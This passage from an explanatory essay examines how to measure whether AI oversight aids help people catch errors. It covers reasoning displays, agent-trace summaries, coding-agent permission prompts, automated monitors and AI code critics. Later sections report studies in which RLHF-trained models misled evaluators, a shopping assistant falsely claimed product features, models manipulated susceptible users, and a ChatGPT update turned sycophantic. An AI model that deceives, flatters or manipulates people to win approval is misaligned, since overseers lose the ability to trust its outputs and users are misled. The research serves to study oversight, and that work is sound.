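These experiments asked people about displays, while a larger one asked how far they trusted the AI. Trust was more closely linked to agreement with the AI's verdict than to sound reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one case each. Each case had a picture and a sentence describing a social situation, a model's reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. In some cases the researchers had removed a step from the reasoning, made it contradict itself or added an invented detail. Half of the verdicts matched the labels in the source dataset. People said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

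Trust and agreement correlated at .82. People who reported an error gave lower ratings for both, with correlations of −.45 for trust and −.29 for agreement. Park and colleagues describe this as a gap between trust and scrutiny, in which people endorse flawed reasoning because they like its conclusion. The averages allow a kinder reading:

| Reasoning | Reported an error (verdict right) | Trust out of 7 (verdict right) | Reported an error (verdict wrong) | Trust out of 7 (verdict wrong) |
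|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 4.45 | 27% | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 31% | 3.72 | 48% | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 3.10 | 82% | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 3.02 | 78% | 1.43 |

People trusted the system much less when its verdict was wrong, and somewhat less when its reasoning was flawed. An overseer should trust it less in both cases. Reporting errors was also negatively correlated with trust, which is reasonable, since finding a mistake is a reason to trust the system less. As Park and colleagues acknowledge, their results don't show that agreement makes people less attentive.

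Trust was a good indicator of wrong verdicts here because people could judge the verdicts themselves. Most adults have views about everyday behaviour and don't need a model's reasoning to form them. The clerk can likewise judge an answer about a clear receipt, but not about an unreadable one. When people can't judge an answer, the manager learns much less from their agreement with it.

In the experiment, people who overlooked an error in flawed reasoning rated their trust at 3.12 on average, nearly the same as people who had seen sound reasoning (3.23), so trust ratings don't reveal whether people missed an error. The hardest flaws to spot were missing steps, since readers have to think of the step themselves, whereas a contradiction is visible in the text. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in unaltered reasoning from six models.

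The other fault is a confident tone. When the researchers added words such as "definitely" and "clearly", 40.5% of people reported an error, compared with 50.4% when the wording was hedged. Trust hardly changed (2.70 and 2.56). These percentages are too low to cover only flawed reasoning, so they seem to include sound reasoning, where reporting an error is a false alarm. Confident wording may therefore have made people less suspicious in general, not just worse at noticing real flaws.

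In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), people's trust ratings and their acceptance of answers rose and fell together. Sixty-eight people checked six factual answers, some with flawed reasoning. Flawed reasoning lowered trust in the information from 4.09 to 3.81 out of 5 and acceptance of the answer from 94% to 86%. When the model expressed confidence rather than doubt in a closing sentence, trust was higher (4.14 versus 3.75), and so was acceptance (96% versus 84%). But a flaw in the reasoning didn't mean that the answer was wrong. In the paper's printed example, the reasoning first places Miami in California, but the answer correctly says that Miami isn't on the West Coast. People who rejected that answer because of the reasoning had noticed a real error but were wrong to reject the answer.

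### People, displays and cases

The exam study and the study of six formats had different results on whether people know which display helps them. The studies' questions may explain part of the difference, since one was about understanding the model and the other about finding errors. Each participant in the exam study also saw only one kind of display, while everyone in the other study saw all six formats. A manager who wants clerks to choose between a trace and a summary should at least let them try both and ask which makes mistakes easier to find.

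Only the exam study pairs a rating of the display with a verdict on the same answer. But it pools the verdicts of 25 people, so its result for raw traces could be a reversal like the one in Ana and Ben's records. Lim and colleagues collected ratings on different problems from the ones where they planted errors, so the ratings and errors can't be matched case by case.

Each person saw only one of the moral cases, so the correlation of −.45 between reporting errors and trust combines differences between people with differences between cases. It also includes the effect of the researchers' own changes to the verdicts and the reasoning. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that those changes alone would produce a correlation of about −.25, even if reporting errors and trust were unrelated among people who saw the same version.

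None of the three papers reports whether the people who value a display most also catch more errors with it. The exam study has the data to check this, but too little to be conclusive. If someone has a 60% chance of being right on each answer, their score on eight answers would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. With 25 people in a group, an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation of nearly .40.

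## Records of an agent's actions and reviews of code

Suppose the software now handles each expense claim from start to finish, instead of just filling in amounts. It opens the employee's email, converts a hotel bill from yen, checks the total against company policy and schedules the payment. The clerk then gets a record of all 60 steps, with a line of text and a screenshot for each.

This record is harder to check than the reasoning behind a single answer. If the model gives only an amount, the clerk can ignore its reasoning and look at the receipt. But when an agent takes 60 steps, a mistake at step 14 may not be visible in the final figure, and reading every step may take longer than processing the claim by hand. The record may also omit assumptions the agent made. For example, the agent may have used the exchange rate on the day of payment, when the company uses the rate on the day of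 the stay. And the clerk may not know what a correct result looks like until they see a result, for instance if the bill turns out to include breakfast for a guest.

### Three studies of a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports all three problems among people checking Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that browses websites, runs code and shows its user a record of its steps. Each of the paper's three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

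In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Together, they and the agent made mistakes in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve answers about how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

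People also disagreed about what the right answer was. The aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and the three people who noticed wanted to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. One of these three also saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was "probably good enough". That isn't a miss in the usual sense, because the overseer saw the error and accepted it. For the other two studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues chose questions with a definite answer.

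The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A short text justified the answer and linked to screenshots. A checklist showed which task requirements the agent had met, then listed the assumptions it had made. The full record was always available next to the summary. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

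| | Flowchart | Text with links | Checklist | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts on wrong outputs | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) | Not tested alone |
| Right verdicts on correct outputs | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 | Not tested alone |
| Average time per output | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds | Not tested alone |
| Average rank for preference (1 is best) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 | 3.00 |
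| Average rank for checking (1 is best) | 3.25 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.00 |

People liked the checklist best and judged wrong outputs most accurately when using it. The flowchart was the worst of the three summaries on both measures. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible plan but not whether the agent carried out each step properly.

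Preference and performance agreed here, but this is weak evidence that they generally do. Two rankings of three designs will match by chance one time in six, and the checklist beat the text with links by a single place in the combined rankings of 12 people. Each summary also came with its own three tasks, so the errors in the checklist's tasks may have been easier to catch. Checking also took longer with the checklist, and people caught about three errors per hour with either the checklist or the text.

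Participants liked the full record least, but it came first when eight of them ranked the displays by how well they supported checking. A display can be tedious to read and still be the only one that contains the detail needed. Participants opened the full record eight times when they had the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the text, so some of the checklist's accuracy may have come from the full record.

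### A faster interface and more confident mistakes

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full record. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross to show its status, and clicking on it took people to the steps and screenshots that supported it. Twelve new participants each judged four outputs with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half of the outputs were wrong.

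| | Ordinary record | New interface | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Seconds taken, when people caught an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence out of 7, all verdicts | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence out of 7, when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

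Because Hedges' *g* is in standard deviations, researchers can use it to compare effects on seconds, percentages and ratings. It includes a small correction, because small samples exaggerate such differences:

*g* = (average with the aid − average without it) / standard deviation × (1 − 3 / (4 × degrees of freedom − 1))

When people missed an error, they were 1.18 points more confident with the new interface than with the old one. The standard deviation was about 1.34 points, so the effect size is 0.88, or 0.85 after the correction. By convention, an effect of 0.8 or more is large. At 0.85, a randomly chosen miss with the new interface would come with more confidence than a randomly chosen miss with the old one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

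A study of 12 people can establish little, as the intervals show. The effect on confidence in missed errors could be anything from almost zero to very large, and even that range is probably too narrow because it treats the 22 misses as if they came from 22 different people. When 12 people each try both versions, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations of each person's change between versions. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.18 standard deviations, they would need about 240 people.

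The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came from the correct outputs, which people wrongly rejected twice with the ordinary record and never with the new interface. The true difference in the share of errors caught could still be nearly 30 percentage points in either direction.

People's confidence may also have become a less useful sign of whether they were right. With the ordinary record, people were much more confident when they accepted a correct output (5.05) than when they accepted a wrong one (3.64). With the new interface, the two averages were 4.71 and 4.82. If that pattern holds up in a larger study, a manager could no longer use reviewers' doubts to decide which approvals to recheck. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be part of the cause. They made the ticks by hand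 but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

People can also check an agent while it works. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can ask permission before they run a command or change a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, attributes such frequent approval to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

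The 97% alone can't show that. If *b* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *h* is the share of those that users refuse, and *f* is the share of safe requests that they refuse, then

approval rate = 1 − [*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and users refuse 3% of the safe ones, they approve 96.9% of all requests when they catch every dangerous one and 97.0% when they catch none. An automated reviewer that examines each request can have an even higher approval rate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI reports that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it reviews.

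Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. This suggests that they read plans more carefully than commands, but people may reject a good plan because they have thought of one they prefer. Testing whether people are checking requires planting an error.

In a study by Anthropic, 1,053 paid professional testers knew that they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated checker, which is part of the "auto mode" that the company was about to make the default, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so using both would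 have stopped 943.

The sample is large enough to make the 13.6% precise, but the testers weren't working on their own code, and people may be more careful when their own work is at risk. The published results also give no false-alarm rate for the testers or the checker in this experiment. A checker that blocked 89% of all commands, safe or not, would have the same hit rate. Anthropic was making a case for its own product, although that doesn't explain why so many people approved a plainly dangerous command.

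Users' low opinion of permission requests seems to match the requests' performance in the experiment, where they seldom led anyone to catch the error. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have switched off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start without any checks. But users may be avoiding the requests only because the interruptions annoy them, and they would probably avoid a more effective interruption too.

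### AI critics of code

Reviewing finished code is slower than approving commands, and AI critics now help by reading the code and commenting on possible faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained at OpenAI. The researchers paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. Contractors then rated four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them.

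CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Contractors preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs and 63% of the time for mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own.

So the raters' preferences matched the results for bugs caught, but these raters had a description of the bug in front of them, which most overseers lack. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed with each other more when they had one. Contractors also tended to rate their own critiques higher than other people rated them. To get opinions on two aids, the accounts manager could tell the clerks where the planted mistakes are before asking which aid pointed them out better.

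The critics also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems more often than people did. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they deleted many and occasionally added their own. Their final critiques were more thorough than those of people working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's critiques, they contained fewer nonexistent bugs but were no more thorough, so people contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

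CriticGPT also checked ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated as flawless, most of which were not about code. When it found a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and confirmed a substantial problem in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6% of "flawless" answers as having a problem that serious. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the critiques, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

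### What reviewers do with a critic's comments

In a small experiment, professional developers used a critic heavily but did not catch more of the planted faults. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review short programs containing planted faults such as logic bugs and duplicated code. They started with nothing for some programs, a GPT-4 review for others, and a complete review that pointed out every planted fault for the rest. The researchers wrote the complete reviews and had ChatGPT rephrase them, but told the developers that an automated tool had produced them.

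| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time in minutes (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews pointed out an average of 42% of the planted faults. Developers who started from these reviews kept 89% of the issues raised but found few of the remaining faults. They concentrated on the lines that GPT-4 had commented on, and most of the extra issues they reported were minor. Tufano and colleagues suggest that reviewers should see the AI's comments only after they have finished their own review.

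Developers reported twice as many of the planted faults with complete reviews as without any help, but they were hardly more confident. The differences in time and confidence could both be due to chance. There were only 24 reviews of each kind, and the results are compatible with GPT-4's reviews halving or doubling the odds of finding a given fault. The complete reviews also contained no false comments, so the study didn't test whether developers would have rejected one.

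Critics have improved greatly since then, but even a better critic can miss faults that depend on information missing from the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small tests in which Claude always found all five textbook bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early. Its detection rate for bugs that break the conventions of a particular field ranged from 0% to 100%. In one of these bugs, a program scheduled aircraft maintenance only when both the flying hours and the number of flights passed a limit, though either should have been enough. If reviewers look mainly where the critic points, as the developers in Tufano's study did, they are likely to miss the bugs it misses, even if they know the convention.

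OpenAI has built a newer code reviewer, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. According to a summary of Trębacz's talk of the same name, it checks all of the company's internal code changes, and 80% of reactions to it are positive. The summary also warns that developers may rely on it too much. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. These figures measure how useful developers say the reviewer is and how often they act on its comments, but not how many more bugs they catch because of it.

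The largest survey of reviewers has the same gap. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company in July and August 2026. Of those who answered questions about AI's effects on their reviewing, 78% said it had improved the quality and 4% said it had made it worse, while 68% said it had made them faster and 11% said slower. But people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of code, perhaps because people with too much to review are more likely to turn to AI.

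Both answers can be true, because AI can speed up each review while other people's AI tools produce even more code to review. The reviewers may also be right about quality, since their tools are much stronger than GPT-4 was in 2024, but the survey didn't count bugs.

Experiments in companies have mostly measured time. *DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI review assistant on more than 200 engineers and found that reviews took less time. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) puts the reduction at 23% per code change. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviewers at Meta took longer when they could see an AI's suggested fix, because they felt they had to check it. Neither result shows whether reviewers caught more errors, since a faster review may be more efficient or just more careless. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls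 for studies that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together.

### Developers' estimates of their own speed

Programmers can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 experienced developers to list tasks they needed to do on projects they knew well, then decided at random, for each of 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI.

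Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). At those rates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, and the developers would estimate that it had taken 48.

The trial is evidence about one kind of self-report, a person's estimate of how much a tool changed their own work. The clerk makes the same kind of estimate when the manager asks how much the strip helped. The trial did not test oversight, since nobody planted errors or scored how well the developers caught the AI's mistakes.

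The measured times were also self-reported. Developers recorded how long they had spent on each task, and the researchers compared the tasks with and without AI. The comparison showed that the developers' own estimates were wrong. They had made those estimates by summing up months of work from memory, and Ericsson and Simon's theory would predict errors in that kind of report.

The slowdown estimate is probably out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for ten of the original developers (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for 47 new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without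 it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

Developers may therefore now be right that AI makes them faster, but the size of the speedup is harder to check. In a May 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group surveyed, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind.

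## Which measure to trust for which decision

The manager can collect all three kinds of evidence about the strip, but they may disagree, and then one of them has to come first. The usual argument puts error-catching gain first:

1. An oversight aid exists to improve overseers' verdicts.
2. Ratings and use can rise while verdicts get no better.
3. So neither ratings nor use can stand in for error-catching gain.

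The opening premise is nearly right. An aid can also be worth having because it saves time, but counting errors caught per hour captures most of that benefit.

Plenty of evidence shows that ratings and use can rise without verdicts improving. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, explanations raised reliance on the AI, but fewer people outperformed it when the explanations were persuasive. Verdicts can also get worse without the ratings changing. In the restaurant-review experiment in *Perceived System Predictability*, the researchers added random noise to some versions of the program. People predicted those versions' labels less accurately but rated them just as predictable.

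The conclusion is stronger than the premises support, because a measure that is sometimes wrong may still be right often enough to be useful. In Nielsen and Levy's collection, people preferred the better interface about three times in four. Suppose the strip raises the hit rate from 50% to 60%, and the manager tests it with 24 planted errors per version, as many as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used to compare their two interfaces. This test would pick the better version about 76% of the time, so a test this small may be no better a guide than asking people which version they prefer. With 133 errors per version, it would pick the better one about 95% of the time.

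People's preferences may be less reliable for AI aids, though. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, people picked the more helpful plan only slightly more often than chance, and in the meals experiment, most people preferred the explanation with which they missed more of the AI's mistakes. How many more errors people catch with an aid should therefore count most, provided that the test is big enough.

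### Objections to counting errors

Planted errors may not resemble real ones. McAleese and colleagues used both planted bugs and natural ones that a reviewer had already found in ChatGPT's code. The natural bugs were easier to spot, as expected, since somebody had already caught them. The planted bugs were harder to spot and more severe, partly because the researchers asked contractors to plant bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed. Neither set represents the errors that reviewers normally miss.

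The choice of planted errors matters less for comparing two aids than for estimating how many errors get through, because both aids face the same ones. But it can still determine which aid does better. The strip will do well if every planted error is a misread digit and badly if most are wrong exchange rates. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, found that making good errors required deleting text as well as altering it. The manager should likewise remove a page from some hotel bills.

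Errors are also rarer in real work than in most tests, and people miss a larger share of them when they are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, although they knew the proportion in advance. A test in which half of the claims are wrong will therefore probably overstate the share of errors that clerks would catch in real work.

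Adding reviewers doesn't always help. Majority votes among seven students seemed to miss more of the rare cancerous cells than individuals did. If seven people each have a 48.9% chance of catching an error, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority will catch it only 47.6% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, a majority will catch it 71% of the time.

The rarest failures are often the most serious, and testing for them takes many cases. Suppose the manager wants to show with 95% confidence that clerks with the strip miss fewer than 1% of fraudulent claims. Even if the clerks catch every fraud in the test, the test must include 299 fraudulent claims, because clerks who miss 1% would still catch 299 in a row about one time in 20.

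Many experiments also test paid participants rather than the people who would use the aid. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were not experts, and that combining experts with the AI might have given quite different results on the hardest academic questions. That is a good reason not to assume a result from an online experiment will hold in a hospital, but it is a weak objection to testing the strip on the clerks who will use it. McAleese and colleagues similarly recruited from the contractors who were already rating ChatGPT's answers.

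Practice can also erase a gain, as it did for the fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues, which is a reason to repeat the count after a few months. Ratings have the same problem. The hardest objection is that nobody may know the right answers where oversight matters most. Researchers have partial substitutes for an answer key, but each depends on its own assumptions.

### The case for ratings and usage records

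How many errors an aid helps catch depends on how often people use it as well as how much it helps when they do. Suppose the strip raises the hit rate by 20 percentage points on the claims where clerks open it, but they find it slow and open it for only 30% of claims. The confidence score raises the hit rate by 10 points on the claims where clerks look at it, which is 90% of them. If clerks choose those claims without regard to difficulty, the strip adds 6 points overall and the score adds 9. The strip would wrongly look like the better aid in a test where everyone had to open it. Asking clerks a few questions about annoyance might have predicted that they would seldom open it.

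*Perceived System Predictability* gives a similar reason for asking people how an aid feels. Students who underestimate how much they learn from an active class, as Deslauriers's students did, may resist it even though it teaches them more. Because the researchers had asked students how much they felt they had learned, they could propose ways to deal with this resistance. A manager who counts only errors won't find out that clerks dislike a helpful strip, and so won't know to explain its results to them or make it faster.

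Complaints can also reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. The intensive-care doctors who found the AI's listed facts physiologically implausible described a specific defect that a designer could investigate. The votes in the study by Lim and colleagues suggested that specific questions can also be a better guide than general ones. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that ratings should complement measures of performance rather than replace them, and this evidence supports that conclusion.

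Usage records are easy to collect continuously from real work. If clerks opened the strip on most claims in January but on only one in ten by June, the manager can tell, without planting errors, that something has changed.

The records are misleading when used to compare verdicts made with and without an aid. In *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), 98 people could ask for AI advice after seeing each factual claim, and they did so in 77.1% of 3,875 trials. People will probably ask more often about some claims than others. Suppose a clerk opens the strip for 20 blurred receipts and gets 14 right (70%), and gets 76 of 80 clear receipts right without it (95%). The strip looks harmful, even if the clerk would have got only 10 of the blurred receipts right without it.

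The manager can fix this by making the strip available on randomly chosen claims. They can then compare all of those claims, whether or not the clerk opened the strip, with the claims where it wasn't available.

### What happens when ratings decide

Picking the best-rated of a few designs is a fairly small risk. If ratings correlate at .44 with how much each design helps, as in Nielsen and Levy's collection, the top-rated of ten designs will on average be 0.68 standard deviations more helpful than a typical one. At Hornbæk and Law's lower correlation of .164, it will be 0.25 better. The most helpful of the ten would be 1.54 better, so choosing by ratings wastes much of the possible gain, but it still beats choosing at random. (These figures assume that ratings and helpfulness follow a normal distribution.)

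Training a model on ratings is riskier than using them to choose from a fixed list, because training creates new outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly with a reward model based on people's preferences. Anything that raises the score becomes more common, whether or not it improves the answers.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes people worse overseers. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages or to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. For the passages, one version of the training used a reward model built from general chatbot preferences, and another used one built for the task. For the programs,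 the reward came from an automatic check with two simple tests, which imitated how the students worked.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
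| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more often correct after training. Each question had only two possible answers, so the readers' error rate of 58.5% was worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Readers used nearly all of their three minutes both before and after the training, so laziness doesn't explain the errors. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read.

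For a time this looked like good evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (2025). Their full analysis, on ICLR Blogposts, shows that the training software cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward a plausible argument but not identify a correct one.

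Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three settings, with full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they put the original faults back but kept the newer model, it learned little, and it still did not gain reward at the expense of accuracy. The faults may not fully explain the original result. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations. Wen and colleagues told them that the missing information was deliberate, because real raters often lack time to check long documents, but the original paper does not mention this.

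The experiment is now poor evidence about RLHF in general, but it still shows what can happen when a judge can't check the answers. When Wen and colleagues trained a model for correctness instead of approval, its accuracy improved and it misled people far less often when it was wrong. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly warns that training against AI judges that have no reference answer can make a model's wrong answers more convincing without improving its accuracy.

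Later work supports the general worry. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated shopping assistant whose training rewarded users' immediate satisfaction. Users could see only a product's price and had to ask the assistant about its features. When the assistant had no information about a feature, it claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's internal probabilities still followed the information it had, so Liang and colleagues conclude that training had changed what it reported but not how it represented the facts. The models were small, and the setting clearly rewarded exaggeration.

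A company that looked only at average complaints would probably not notice a model that manipulates a small group of users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the users who were open to it, even when these were only 2% of the total, and behaved properly with everyone else.

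Ratings also helped produce a bad update to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. One of its changes added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, and their ratings and usage looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

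The testers' vague complaints were a better warning than thousands of clicks, possibly because the testers' job was to notice faults rather than to enjoy the conversation. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong.

An AI assistant that writes explanations for overseers would come under the same pressure if its developer trained it on "Was this helpful?" clicks. McAleese and colleagues also trained their code critic partly on people's ratings, but most of the code contained planted bugs, and the raters knew where they were. One reason they give for this setup is that style affects people's preferences, so a critic can look better than it is when judged by preferences alone.

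### Matching the measure to the decision

| Decision | Main evidence | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which early designs to drop | Complaints and answers to specific questions | Whether people open the aid |
| Which of two or three aids to adopt | Errors caught and false alarms raised, per claim and per hour | Preference, if the aids perform about equally |
| Whether to claim that oversight works | Hit rate on realistic errors, at a realistic error rate | Expert audits of accepted outputs |
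| Whether an aid still works after release | A steady trickle of planted errors | Usage records, complaints and audits |

Early in a project, a designer may have ten sketches and no software, so counting errors is impractical. Asking a few clerks what they can't read or find takes little time, and a wrong answer does limited harm if several designs go on to the next round. Small differences in average ratings are too weak a reason to drop a design.

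A comparison is enough to choose an aid, but whether oversight works depends on the share of errors caught. If the strip raises the hit rate from 60% to 80%, the manager should buy it. But one error in five still gets through, and the clerks' satisfaction, however high, doesn't justify telling the company's auditors that errors are under control.

After release, the manager could plant one error in every 100 claims and remove it before payment. If the department checks 10,000 claims a week, that gives 100 planted errors, enough to estimate a hit rate of 80% to within about 8 percentage points. Four weeks of results would narrow the margin to about 4 points.

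Planting errors can also change how people work. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images and get feedback on some images with known answers. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the other images. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the known-answer images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images, and their misses and false alarms became more evenly balanced. A manager could plant errors often to keep clerks alert, but the hit rate on those errors would then no longer describe clerks who work without them.

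### A test of the strip

A fair test would go through these steps:

1. Set up at least three arms, one with no aid, one with the strip and one with the confidence score. Everyone should see the amount that the software filled in. In their experiment on meals, Buçinca and colleagues also had a group with no AI recommendation at all, which let them separate the benefit of the recommendation from that of the explanation.

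2. Collect natural errors by having someone check a random batch of old claims thoroughly, and add planted ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) has a good scheme for planting errors in scientific papers. For each paper, it keeps one clean copy to measure false alarms and makes three copies with errors. Each of those gets four errors, one of each type, and across the three copies every type appears once as subtle, once as clear and once as blatant. Spreading the errors out keeps any one copy from looking absurdly bad.

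3. Assign clerks to arms at random, and make sure that each error appears in every arm. Sabouri and colleagues tied each of their 40 factual claims to one of eight styles of advice, so every style had its own five claims. Advice that explained the logic step by step went with some of the largest gains in accuracy, while people preferred a style that offered loosely related context. But some of the difference in accuracy may have come from the claims.

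4. Record the verdict and what the clerk thinks is wrong before asking for any ratings. Hold back the results until the ratings are in. Participants in the study by Sabouri and colleagues learned whether they were right after each claim and rated the advice after every five, so their ratings may partly reflect their scores.

5. Pay for good verdicts, counting both misses and false alarms. A bonus for each error caught would reward clerks for flagging everything.

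6. Repeat the test after a few weeks of normal use, with new errors.

*Incentive-Tuning* (2026) notes that few studies of AI-assisted decisions discuss how incentives may have affected the results, although paid participants have little else at stake. Even a careful payment scheme can reward false confidence. For each program, Wen and colleagues paid students $9 for a right verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence, a right verdict earned $4 and a wrong one earned $2. An "unsure" answer earned $2. A student who was guessing would therefore earn an average of $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by admitting to being unsure. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence ratings as probabilities.

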